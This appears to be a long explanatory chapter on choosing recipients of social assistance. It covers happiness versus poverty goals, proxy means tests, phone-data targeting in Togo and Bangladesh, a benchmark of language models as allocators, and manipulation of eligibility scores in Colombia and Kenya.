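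Most of this difference came from judgements about evidence, not from a dispute over whether happiness matters. GiveWell thought that the trials probably exaggerated the effects of therapy, that the benefits would be smaller outside a trial, and that they might fade sooner. It also expected smaller benefits for the patient's family, which can change the total considerably. For a patient with four relatives, the total is three times the patient's own gain if each relative gains half as much as the patient, but 1.4 times if each gains a tenth as much. Several modest doubts also multiply, so four separate reductions of 30% would turn a ratio of 9 into one of about 2.2.

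Both organisations have since changed their figures. The Happier Lives Institute cut its ratio for StrongMinds to 3.7 in late 2023 and raised it to a little over 5 a year later. In late 2024 GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's grants did three to four times as much good as it had thought, largely because they also benefit neighbours who don't receive one. If the rest of GiveWell's 2023 comparison stayed the same, therapy would now be worth about 0.6 to 0.8 times as much as cash, so new evidence about cash alone may have reversed GiveWell's ranking.

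In one trial, Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro (2020) offered some people in rural Kenya a five-week course of psychological support and gave others a cash grant of about $1,000. A year later, the people with grants were consuming more and were in better psychological health than the comparison group. The course had no measurable effect on either outcome. But it was open to people who were not in distress, so the trial provides little evidence about therapy for patients with depression. The course also cost much less per person than the grant.

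A ministry that wanted to maximise happiness would therefore have good reason to fund therapy for people with depression, but not to expect a ninefold advantage. It should also check who the patients are. In rich countries, such a ministry might well spend money on people like Emil. In poor countries, most of the patients are poor themselves, so the goals of happiness and poverty reduction conflict less over whom to help than over what to give them.

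### Drawing the frontier

When two goals conflict, a ministry can ask how much of one it must give up to do better on the other. Economists plot this trade-off as a frontier, a curve showing the best achievable result on one goal for each level of the other. A policy below the curve is wasteful because another policy would do better on at least one goal and no worse on the other.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, developed an early method for tracing this curve when an algorithm selects people. Each person has a score a for what selecting them would add to one goal, and a score b for the other. The algorithm combines the two as

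(1 − s) × a + s × b,

where s is a weight between 0 and 1. It selects everyone whose combined score is at least zero or, if places are limited, those with the highest scores. Running it again for every s from 0 to 1 traces out the frontier.

In the earlier example, the combined score gives a weight of 1 − s to the fall in shortfall, in dollars a day, and a weight of s to the rise in life satisfaction. Asha's score is 0.4 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s and Emil's is 0.5 × s. They tie when s is 0.5, and the algorithm picks Emil when s is higher. It never picks Dina, because Emil's therapy has the same effect on shortfall as her grant and raises life satisfaction more.

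The weight s can be interpreted only alongside the units it applies to. If the software recorded the shortfall in cents, the options would tie at s = 0.99, even though nobody's values had changed. An exchange rate is clearer. Here, the choice changes when the ministry values one point of life satisfaction as much as $1 a day of poverty reduction.

Exchange rates also make sense for whole programmes. Suppose the ministry has $1 million to spend on cash grants or mental health care, and therapy helps the most severely ill patients most. If the ministry treats them first, the first half of the therapy budget produces 350 WELLBYs and the second half 150.

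| Division of the $1 million | Fall in total shortfall | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|
| All on cash grants | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| Half on each | $500,000 | 400 |
| All on therapy | 0 | 500 |

The table gives a minister a concrete choice, which a request to "set s" does not. Moving the first half of the money from cash to therapy costs $500,000 of poverty reduction and gains 300 WELLBYs, or about $1,700 for each WELLBY. Moving the second half gains only 100 more, at $5,000 each. A minister who values a WELLBY at less than $1,700 of poverty reduction should choose cash, and one who values it at more than $5,000 should choose therapy. Anyone in between should split the budget.

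Rolf and colleagues prove that the frontier has this shape in general, with each further gain on one goal requiring a larger sacrifice of the other. A small move away from a policy designed for only one goal can therefore sacrifice very little of that goal. In their test on about 40,000 videos promoted by YouTube, giving some weight to video quality raised average quality substantially, with an almost negligible loss of user engagement. By the same reasoning, a ministry that now targets only need could probably gain a good deal by giving a little weight to impact.

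In practice a and b are predictions, and errors in them shrink the achievable frontier. If the predicted scores are well calibrated, so that people with a predicted gain of 0.3 gain 0.3 on average, using them directly is still the best policy based on those scores. Otherwise, the loss is at most (1 − s) times the average error in a plus s times the average error in b. The more weight a ministry puts on a goal it predicts badly, the more it can lose. Software predicts happiness poorly, which counts against it as a goal for a system that selects individuals.

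The method adds up scores person by person, so it cannot handle a goal such as making the worst-off person in the country better off, which depends on everyone's position at once. It also works best when the ministry can fund a programme in part. With projects that can't be funded in part, varying the weight can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a clinic would produce 500 WELLBYs and no poverty reduction, a cash scheme 100 WELLBYs and $1 million of poverty reduction, and a mixed project 250 WELLBYs and $450,000. Neither of the others beats the mixed project on both counts, but no exchange rate puts it first. If there are only a few projects, officials should show ministers all of them.

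### Finding where the choice changes

A ministry can calculate the value of a disputed parameter at which its decision would change, instead of trying out a few values. For example, suppose the parameter is α, the priority given to people with low wellbeing, and that Asha rates her life at 3 out of 10 and Emil rates his at 6.

| Choice | Disputed parameter | Changes at | Values in use or in evidence |
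|---|---|---|---|
| Dina or Asha, by economic welfare | η | 1.25 | 1.0 and 1.3 in UK guidance of February 2026 |
| Asha or Dina, by poverty gap | Poverty line | $2.70 | $2.15 and $3.00, the World Bank's old and new lines |
| Emil or Asha, by life satisfaction | α | 2.2 | 0.48 in a UK survey, about 1.8 to 3.5 in gambles |
| Most-helped or poorest half in Kenya, by economic welfare | η | 0.83 | 1 to 1.5, the range in the UK discount rate review |

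In each row, the option named first ranks higher when η is below the value in the third column, and the other ranks higher when η is above it. The Kenyan figure is a rough calculation from the averages for the two halves. It is the η at which the greater value of money to the poorest half offsets their smaller gain, so that (911 ÷ 503)^η equals 405 ÷ 247. This figure is below the whole range in the review, so a British official who had to choose between the two halves should choose the poorest. That choice could change because the effects are uncertain. If the most-helped half gained 2.5 times as much as the poorest half, the figure would rise to about 1.5.

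The choice between Asha and Dina is much closer. The value of η that the UK Treasury used for comparing rich and poor favours Asha, while the value it used for discounting favours Dina. The poverty gap's answer depends on where the poverty line is set. With a line of $3.00, Dina counts as poor too, and the poverty gap favours her because the grant would remove $0.70 of her shortfall, compared with $0.40 of Asha's. The squared gap would still favour Asha. A minister who wants Asha to come first should therefore choose a measure that gives extra weight to the very poor, rather than rely on where the line falls.

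A ministry can do the same with uncertain facts. Emil's therapy ranks first on happiness as long as it raises his life satisfaction by more than 0.13 points, the gain from Dina's grant, so the estimate of 0.5 could be almost four times too high without changing the decision. This also shows where more research would help. A larger trial may settle a choice that depends on how well therapy works, but if the choice depends on η or α, better data about the programme won't settle it, and somebody with the authority has to choose the value.

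## Building the allocation rule

Once a ministry has a goal, it needs a rule for applying it to people whose consumption or happiness nobody has measured. Programmes for poor households usually build this rule by surveying a small sample and apply it to everyone else.

### From a survey to a rule

A proxy means test takes six steps:

1. Interviewers visit a random sample of households. They measure consumption in detail and record facts that an official could check later, such as household size and the material of the roof.
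2. Officials decide which of these facts the rule may use.
3. Analysts fit a model that predicts consumption, or more often its logarithm, from the permitted facts.
4. They test the model on households whose data they did not use to fit it, since any model will partly fit the accidents of its own sample.
5. Officials set a cutoff and pay a fixed amount to every household whose prediction falls below it. They can also let the amount vary with the facts, which made reducing poverty much cheaper in the 34-country study.
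6. Staff collect the permitted facts from everyone who might qualify, and the software applies the rule.

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this in southern Bangladesh. They surveyed 5,006 households and recorded 45 facts about each. They fitted the model to a random 75% of the households, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The detailed consumption interviews cost roughly $10 per household, while a 15-minute visit to collect basic facts cost about $1.25.

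The type of model matters little. The best model in Bangladesh was a form of linear regression that drops predictors that add little. It identified 52% of the poorest households, against 51% for ordinary regression and 48% for a random forest. In *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), which covers nine African countries, ordinary regression explained from 12% of the variation in consumption in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. Gradient boosting did slightly better in four countries and slightly worse in five.

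### A small proxy means test

Suppose a survey produces this formula for daily consumption per person:

predicted consumption = $3.20 − $0.20 × household members + $0.90 if the roof is metal + $0.40 if the household owns a bicycle.

The poverty line is $3.00, and the ministry pays every household with a prediction below it. The figures are invented.

| Household | Members | Metal roof | Bicycle | Predicted | Actual | Result |
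|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming family | 6 | No | No | $2.00 | $1.80 | Correctly paid |
| Couple with two children | 4 | No | No | $2.40 | $2.60 | Correctly paid |
| Trader and his wife | 2 | No | No | $2.80 | $4.10 | Inclusion error |
| Widow with two children | 3 | Yes | No | $3.50 | $2.10 | Exclusion error |
| Teacher's family | 3 | Yes | Yes | $3.90 | $4.40 | Correctly refused |

The trader's business does well, but he has never replaced his thatched roof. The widow's husband put up the metal roof before he died. The formula gives $3.50 to every household of three with a metal roof and no bicycle, and it cannot distinguish the households that have become poor.

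One of the three poor households gets nothing, so the exclusion error is a third. One of the three recipients isn't poor, so the inclusion error is also a third. The two rates are equal whenever a programme has exactly as many places as there are poor households, and most researchers set up their comparisons this way. If the ministry raised the cutoff to $3.60, it would reach the widow and cut the exclusion error to zero, but it would still pay the trader, and the programme would cost a third more.

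### Ranking by need or maximising the objective directly

In a proxy means test, analysts first predict everyone's consumption as accurately as they can, including that of households that will never qualify, and then rank people by those predictions. Empirical welfare maximisation, which Kitagawa and Tetenov set out in 2018, has no separate prediction step. The ministry lists the rules it would be willing to use, and the software uses past data to estimate how much welfare each rule would have produced and selects the one with the highest estimate.

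In symbols, the software chooses a rule π from the permitted list to

maximise (1/n) × Σ π(x) × s subject to the budget,

where the sum covers the n people in the data, π(x) is 1 if the rule would help a person with features x and 0 if not, and s is a score for what helping that person achieves. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so the score has to come from comparisons. In a trial that offers a course to half the applicants by lottery, s is 2y for people who got the course and −2y for people who did not, where y is their outcome.

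These scores look odd for any one person, but their average is correct. Suppose two participants each earn £13,000 and two non-participants each earn £11,000. Their scores, in thousands of pounds, are 26, 26, −22 and −22. The average is 2, or £2,000, which is the difference in earnings between the groups.

Now suppose a trial of a job course covers four equally large groups, and the ministry can afford places for half of the people.

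| Time out of work | Earnings without the course | Earnings with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | £14,000 | £14,500 | £500 |
| 6 to 12 months | £11,000 | £13,000 | £2,000 |
| 1 to 2 years | £8,000 | £9,500 | £1,500 |
| Over 2 years | £5,000 | £5,500 | £500 |

Ranking by need gives the places to everyone who has been out of work for over a year, for an average gain of £1,000. If the ministry will accept any pair of groups, the software compares all six pairs and picks the middle two, which gain £1,750 on average. The choice of y reflects the ministry's values. If y is the logarithm of earnings, the software still picks the middle two groups. With an η of 2, it picks the two groups who have been out of work longest, as ranking by need does.

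With many features, there are so many possible rules that some will look excellent by luck. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore restricted the list, for instance to rules with one or two cutoffs. They proved that the chosen rule's expected shortfall from the best permitted rule then has an upper limit that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves the limit. Claimants can also read a short rule. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Casacuberta and Hardt that finding a good allocation can require less data than estimating accurately who gains how much.

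### When a ministry needs an experiment

Ranking by need doesn't require an experiment. An ordinary survey of people who are not in the programme shows how they fare without it.

Maximising the objective directly doesn't require one either, if the ministry is willing to assume the effect, as the 34-country study did for cash. That assumption is much harder to justify for a job course or therapy, because nobody can infer their effects from their price.

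A randomised trial is the best source of evidence on how much different people benefit from help. In 2021 Athey and Wager extended the theory to ordinary administrative records. The simplest case is when the records capture everything that affected both who got help and how they fared. If they leave something out, the results can mislead. Suppose caseworkers tend to send their most motivated clients on a training course without recording motivation. The course would then seem more effective than it was, and the software would send places to whichever groups had been full of motivated people. Statisticians call this confounding. Athey and Wager's method can sometimes get round it if chance also influenced who took the course, for instance because a lottery decided who was invited to apply.

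### Need against effect in five trials

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials to test whether estimating effects is worth the trouble. They compared deprivation targeting, which they call risk-based, with impact targeting, which they call effect-based.

| Trial | People or households | Outcome | Which did better |
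|---|---|---|---|
| Capital grants to very poor households in India | 796 | Spending | No clear difference |
| Job training in the United States | 722 | Income | Effect-based, but within the margin of error |
| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | Test scores | Effect-based |
| Liquorice gargle before surgery | 236 | Sore throat | No clear difference |
| Acupuncture for chronic headache | 401 | Headache severity | No clear difference |

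The table uses an unweighted sum of outcomes. Sharma and Wilder got similar results with the Nash product and with a sum that counts someone at the 75th percentile of risk twice as much as someone at the 25th. People at higher risk seemed to gain more in most of the trials, though not from job training, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Risk-based targeting therefore tended to beat a lottery, but not by a clear margin.

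Effect-based targeting won clearly only in the largest trial, which suggests that the others had too little data, though five trials are few to judge from. To see what better data might achieve, the researchers ran a simulation in which the software could partly see people's outcomes in advance. Effect-based targeting then won in all five trials under the plain sum. The researchers also introduced confounding by deleting up to 40% of the participants who did best and of the non-participants who did worst. Effect-based targeting kept its lead except in the Indian trial, where risk-based targeting won under the Nash product once the confounding was severe. Where effect-based targeting worked at all, a policymaker usually had to value high-risk people at least 4.5 times as much as low-risk ones before preferring to rank by risk.

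These simulated gains are probably too large, because the researchers used people's actual outcomes both to select them and to measure the benefit. A trainee who happened to get a good job therefore counts as someone the training helped. For a ministry whose only evidence is one trial with a few hundred people, the results on real predictions are the better guide, and they give little reason to abandon ranking by need.

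### Togo

In 2020 Togo had no register of poor households and its last census was nine years old. The government first offered its Novissi payments, about $10 every two weeks, to informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter roll. When it extended the programme to rural areas, it used satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. A model then used data on calls, texts and other phone use to rank phone subscribers in those cantons.

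Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared this with the alternatives. The money was enough for 29% of people, so they measured what share of the poorest 29% each method would have reached. They also simulated a national programme covering the same share of people.

| Way of choosing recipients | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
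|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 22% | 24% |
| Poorest occupations first | 41% | 52% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 63% |
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |

The phone model reached 47%, 8 points more than the 39% that the best geographic rule, choosing whole prefectures, would have reached. People often quote the larger gap between 47% and 33%. The original rule would have done worse than a lottery in these areas, but the government designed it for city workers who had lost their jobs in the lockdown, not for the rural poor. In the national simulation, paying farm workers did slightly better than the phone model.

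The rural figures also rely on an indirect measure of poverty, because the researchers could not measure consumption over the phone. They counted people as poor according to a proxy means test that explains about 48% of the variation in consumption, and they had trained the phone model on the same score. The 47% therefore measures how well phone records reproduce that score. The records could be less accurate at identifying people with low consumption.

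### Bangladesh

The Bangladesh study compares phone records with consumption itself. In 2023 GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar district, aiming for the poorest 21%. Aiken and colleagues computed 1,578 statistics from each household's phone records and trained a model on them. The model identified 32% of the poorest households, compared with 52% for the proxy means test and 42% for a ten-question scorecard. A lottery would have included 21% of them.

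Phone records probably did badly because people in the district live in similar circumstances. The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, on work in four countries, reports that phone models were more accurate in national samples than in purely rural or purely urban ones, and that they predicted lasting wealth better than current consumption or income. The lower accuracy in rural samples is consistent with the finding that phone data helped most in rural Togo. The phone model was less accurate there than in the country as a whole, but geographic targeting lost even more accuracy, since nearly everyone in a poor canton is poor.

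The researchers also asked 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood to meet and agree on who was worst off. These meetings identified 26% of the poorest households, only a little better than chance. Residents were more likely than the algorithms to choose widows and widowers, so they may have been judging by something other than consumption. In a later survey, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than the phone method. That comparison is unreliable because the payments made through the meetings were much smaller and more recent, and the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

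Even the best-performing method missed 48% of the households it was meant to identify. The researchers describe their proxy means test as a best case, with fresh data and no limits on which facts the formula could use.

### People with no phone or record

All of these rules need data about a household to rank it. According to *Predicting Poverty* (2025), studies of proxy means tests rarely discuss households missing from the data. Yet the median register of poor households in low- and middle-income countries covers only 21% of households.

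The 47% for Togo leaves out people without phones, because the survey behind it covered only phone subscribers. If the 15% of people in households without a phone were no poorer than everyone else, the programme would have found about 40% of all the poor in those cantons. Geographic targeting would also have missed people without phones, since Novissi paid people by phone.

One lesson GiveDirectly drew from the programme in Bangladesh was that the most vulnerable people are the least likely to have a phone. The survey data for Cox's Bazar don't support this. Only 4% of households there had no phone, and they consumed slightly more on average than the others ($6.49 per person per day, compared with $6.15). Whether phones exclude the poorest therefore needs to be checked in each place.

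The rule also has to cover households whose records are missing. The Bangladesh researchers put such households last in the queue. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues gave them the average score in their simulations for Ethiopia. In a programme that reaches only the poorest 5%, both methods exclude these households, because an average score is not enough to qualify. A ministry that wants to reach them could reserve some places for people who apply in person.

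### How quickly rules go out of date

A household's characteristics change after the survey, and so does the link between those characteristics and wealth. Owning a mobile phone may indicate wealth one year and be almost universal five years later.

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) uses ten years of surveys from four African countries to measure how much less accurate proxy means tests become when they are not updated. With current data, the tests had average inclusion and exclusion errors of 42.4%. The errors rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Governments typically update every five to eight years, by which time the error rate would be about 51% to 56%.

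Outdated household data did roughly three times as much damage as an outdated formula. Refitting the formula on a new sample is cheaper than resurveying every household, but it doesn't correct old records, such as one that still lists a cow that died in 2021. The researchers weighed the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected benefits, and they recommend updating both the data and the formula every one to three years.

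Models that predict poverty from phone data also become less accurate over time. In Togo, when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly enough to cancel the model's advantage over geographic targeting. Community judgements may stay accurate for longer. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study from Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test was more accurate than community selection at first but less accurate within a year. Communities had given more weight to characteristics that predicted who would be poor later.

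Sudden shocks are harder to handle than gradual change. When a drought or a price rise cuts what people eat, their roofs and schooling stay the same, so a prediction based on them doesn't change. A World Bank blog post on this problem points out that a more sophisticated algorithm cannot recover information missing from its inputs. *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) concludes from simulations and evidence from Afghanistan, Uganda and Rwanda that better survey questions help more than more complex models. The questions need to cover things that change as fast as welfare does, which might include how many meals a family ate last week.

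### When to pay for better predictions

Money spent on finding poor people cannot be given to them. In the Bangladesh study, a $5 million programme had to choose 21,000 households out of 100,000. Screening them with a proxy means test would cost about $178,000 and leave $229 for each recipient. The phone method would cost $47,000 and leave $236.

The extra accuracy was worth far more than $7 a household. Using an η of 3, the researchers estimated that the proxy means test would achieve 58.5% of the welfare gain from perfect targeting, the phone method 45.1% and a lottery 32.6%. In Togo the phone method did better than the proxy means test, at 68.1% against 65.7%. The programme there had to screen twice as many households on the same budget, each visit cost about $4, and the phone model was more accurate. The Togo figures leave out households without phones, so they overstate how well the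 phone method performs.

The better method depends on the budget per household screened. If a visit costs $4, the proxy means test does better than the cheaper method above $15 per household on the Bangladesh figures and above $51 on the Togo figures. Of 95 countries with data on cash assistance, 66 spend more than $51 and 10 spend less than $15, so most governments can afford visits. These thresholds use an η of 3, which is twice the top of the range in the UK's discount rate review. A lower η gives mistakes less weight and would probably favour the cheaper method more often.

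Whether to collect more data or pay more recipients also depends on the objective. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a programme in Ethiopia that initially has data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them. Each questionnaire costs $13 and each grant $100.

- If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, adding recipients does much more good than adding the same share of households to the data, but costs about eight times as much. The two effects cancel out, so the programme should expand both together.
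- If the aim is to maximise welfare, again with an η of 3, the ministry should spend much of its initial budget on data. Unlike a count of poor households, this objective rewards finding the very poorest.

Among German job seekers, by contrast, they found that records of people's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the achievable gain in predicting long-term unemployment, and other types of data added little. Once the agency has linked those records, it should probably spend any additional money on expanding caseworker capacity.

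Sometimes it is better to help everyone in the poorest areas than to rank individuals. In their theoretical model, Jacobsen and Kohli find that this is more efficient when budgets are small, data are expensive, areas differ greatly and individual welfare is hard to predict. It also spares people some embarrassment, since neighbours can tell that a family is poor if it receives an individually targeted benefit. But the better approach depends on the programme. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of eviction prevention in which contacting selected individuals did substantially better than contacting whole neighbourhoods.

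### Language models as allocators

Instead of using the formula, a ministry could describe the applicants to a large language model and let it decide. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 such models allocate a scarce resource.

The recipients in the test were 12 smaller language models. In each round the allocator gave a maths problem or a factual question to one recipient, and the researchers treated each task as a job opportunity. If the recipient failed, the allocator could reassign the task. The researchers chose 63 sequences of 50 tasks in which the same recipients kept doing best, so the allocator had to choose between getting tasks done and sharing them out.

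The score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. Efficiency is the number of tasks solved divided by the cost of the recipients' answers.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Simple rule: one of the most efficient so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
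| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Lottery | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.53 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 High, the lowest-scoring language model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two one-line rules beat every language model, and a lottery beat all but five. A third simple rule, which picked from the six most efficient recipients, did worse than any of them. Models that people rate highly in conversation did not do better here, partly because they relied too much on each recipient's initial ratings and too little on how the recipient then performed.

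Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism. That seems too generous, because an allocator designed to maximise only output should have come close to the efficient rule's 122, and none of the models got above 70. Their allocations were unequal without being especially productive. Memory may explain part of this, since the researchers showed the models only the last three rounds, while the simple rules used running totals.

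A ministry should worry more about the models' sensitivity to wording than about their ranking. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6.3. The same threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23. Asking the models to regard fairness as a value in itself raised fairness by only 0.02 on average.

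The models in this test date from 2025, and the much stronger ones that have since replaced them may well score higher. Researchers continue to audit language models as allocators, as in *Fair Like Us?* (2026). But a ministry that uses any language model as its allocation rule still has to treat every word of the prompt as part of the policy, and test the model on past cases whenever somebody edits the prompt or the supplier updates the model. If the ministry already knows what it wants to maximise, it would do better to use the language model to help write a formula, and then allocate by that formula.

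## Watching what optimisation does to the measure

A family's roofing material can be a good guide to how much the family consumes. But once a ministry uses roofs to decide who gets money, some families will put off replacing theirs, and some officials will record metal roofs as thatch. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, which is now called Goodhart's law.

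A measure can fail in three ways. People can change what the system records about them. The system can record something that was never the ministry's goal, such as spending on health care instead of health. The software can find a policy that scores well only because of a flaw in the formula. A check that catches one of these failures can miss the others. All three differ from a model's ordinary loss of accuracy over time, which happens even if nobody responds to the model.

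### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the early 1990s Colombia introduced a proxy means test that gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. In urban areas, families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program that calculated the scores, but municipalities carried out the interviews and entered the answers.

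Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, the distribution of scores showed no clear jump at the cutoff of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference kept growing until 2003.

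To find out how this happened, the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched, so whoever was cheating had usually changed the answers rather than the scores. They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious similarities, 97% of whom were below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and their forms had the same supervisor and data entry person.

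Politicians had a motive, because voters wanted the insurance. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. Before officials had the formula, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around elections. Some families reportedly cheated too, by hiding belongings or borrowing children. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that the manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

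A recession could also have pushed more people below 47, but it would not have caused a sharp jump at the cutoff. Camacho and Conover checked this by calculating scores from household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people's answers had no effect on their benefits. Those scores showed no jump.

### A rule that expects gaming

Designers usually respond to gaming by leaving out facts that are easy to fake or by keeping the rule secret. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested another approach in Kenya. They estimated how easily people could change each fact, then weighted the facts to account for those changes.

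Suppose a person receives a payment of a + b × x, where x is something the system observes, such as the number of calls they make. Without any incentive they would choose x₀. Moving away from x₀ costs them ½ × c × (x − x₀)², where c is high for behaviour that is hard to change. The person does best by choosing

x = x₀ + b/c,

so they change their behaviour more when the reward b is large and the cost c is small. The standard method chooses a and b as if everyone would stay at x₀. The robust method chooses them to minimise the average of

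(y − a − b × (x₀ + b/c))²,

where y is the payment that the person ought to get.

If everyone increased x by the same amount, the ministry could lower a to compensate. The damage comes from differences between people. In Kenya, people near the top of the range in gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom, so a rule that ignores this difference partly rewards skill at gaming.

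The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, participants' pay did not depend on what they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers estimated that a reward of one US cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls.

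In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a particular group, such as high earners. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard or a robust rule, and whether it showed people the formula. The table gives the typical error, which is the difference between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

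| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the researchers disclosed the robust rule instead, the error was only 9.3% higher than with the hidden standard rule. These figures are averages over several characteristics. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage could have been due to chance.

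To predict income, the robust rule put about three quarters less weight on texts sent and 13% less on calls made. Dropping every easily changed behaviour would have been simpler but would have thrown away useful information.

Secrecy gave some protection, because people who did not know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, for example by sending more texts even though high earners send fewer. But a determined person can work out a hidden rule. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to decipher a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

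A ministry should be cautious about relying on this method. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income among the participants, and average payouts were under $4 a week, so a more valuable benefit could provoke much more gaming. Estimating c also takes an experiment. When the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond, the costs implied by their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. The method also assumes that each person bears the cost of their own gaming. In Colombia, an official who entered the same answers for thousands of families could falsify them at almost no cost per family, even for facts that a family would find hard to fake.

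### When money depends on a happiness score

Life satisfaction scores are even easier to manipulate than text messages. Suppose a ministry pays £1,000 to anyone who rates their life at 3 or below. A person who would honestly answer 5 can say 3, and no inspector can prove them wrong. In the notation above, c is close to zero. Once enough people do this, a low answer no longer shows who is unhappy, and the main losers are unhappy people whose answers are slightly too high to qualify.

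Paying organisations for improvements creates a similar problem. The befriending service raised satisfaction by 0.2 points, a gain worth £2.6 million. If its staff had encouraged people to dwell on their troubles before the first survey, and this had lowered their answers by half a point, the service would have recorded a gain of 0.7 points, apparently worth £9.1 million, without anyone lying.

Anonymous surveys are less exposed to manipulation because respondents gain nothing by changing their answers. In a national sample of 300,000, one person who says 0 instead of 5 lowers the average by less than 0.00002 points. The closest real evidence comes from the Colombian household surveys, which stayed smooth at the cutoff while the official scores did not, although they asked about housing and schooling, not feelings. This protection would weaken if a government based grants on each town's average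 satisfaction, because a town's leaders could urge residents to give low scores.

A ministry that wants to maximise happiness should therefore use satisfaction scores to choose between programmes, but select individual recipients by facts it can check.

### Changing behaviour to stay eligible

People can also qualify by actually changing their circumstances, which may do them more harm than giving a false answer. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, as Björkegren and colleagues note. Turning down a good job to keep looking poor harms a family far more than hiding a television does, and an audit will not detect it because the record is true.

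Devpolicy Blog cites a review of seven randomised trials in six countries, which found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage adults from working. But the blogger's own research found a more specific effect in Indonesia, where the government made cash payments in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to compensate households for cuts in fuel subsidies. In the first year after the later programmes, employment was about 2% lower relative to its average and formal employment was about 8% lower, though the effects soon faded. Recipients became less likely to move into formal jobs, but those already in formal jobs were not significantly more likely to leave them.

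The eligibility rule was the likely cause. The payments did not fall as people earned more, but the later rounds ranked households by employment status and occupation. A formal job also lets the government see a family's income, so people near the cutoff may have feared losing future payments. In Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings, formal employment fell as well.

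These findings are compatible with the seven trials. A trial that measures whether adults work at all can miss a shift from formal to informal work. And when recipients are chosen by lottery, people cannot improve their chances by avoiding a registered job. The trials are good evidence of how cash affects people's willingness to work, but a ministry also needs to know how its selection rule changes their behaviour.

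Nobody knows much about how people respond to a machine learning rule they cannot understand. They might stop trying to fit the criteria, or they might avoid anything that could count against them, including a pay rise. Frequent reassessment based on current earnings records could make this avoidance worse, because people would expect any increase in their income to affect their next payment.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

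A measure can fail even if nobody games it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software of a kind that affected millions of patients in the United States. Health systems used it to find people with complex needs who should get extra help. It ranked patients by the likely cost of their care.

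Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Cost therefore understated how ill they were, even though sick people usually need more treatment. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

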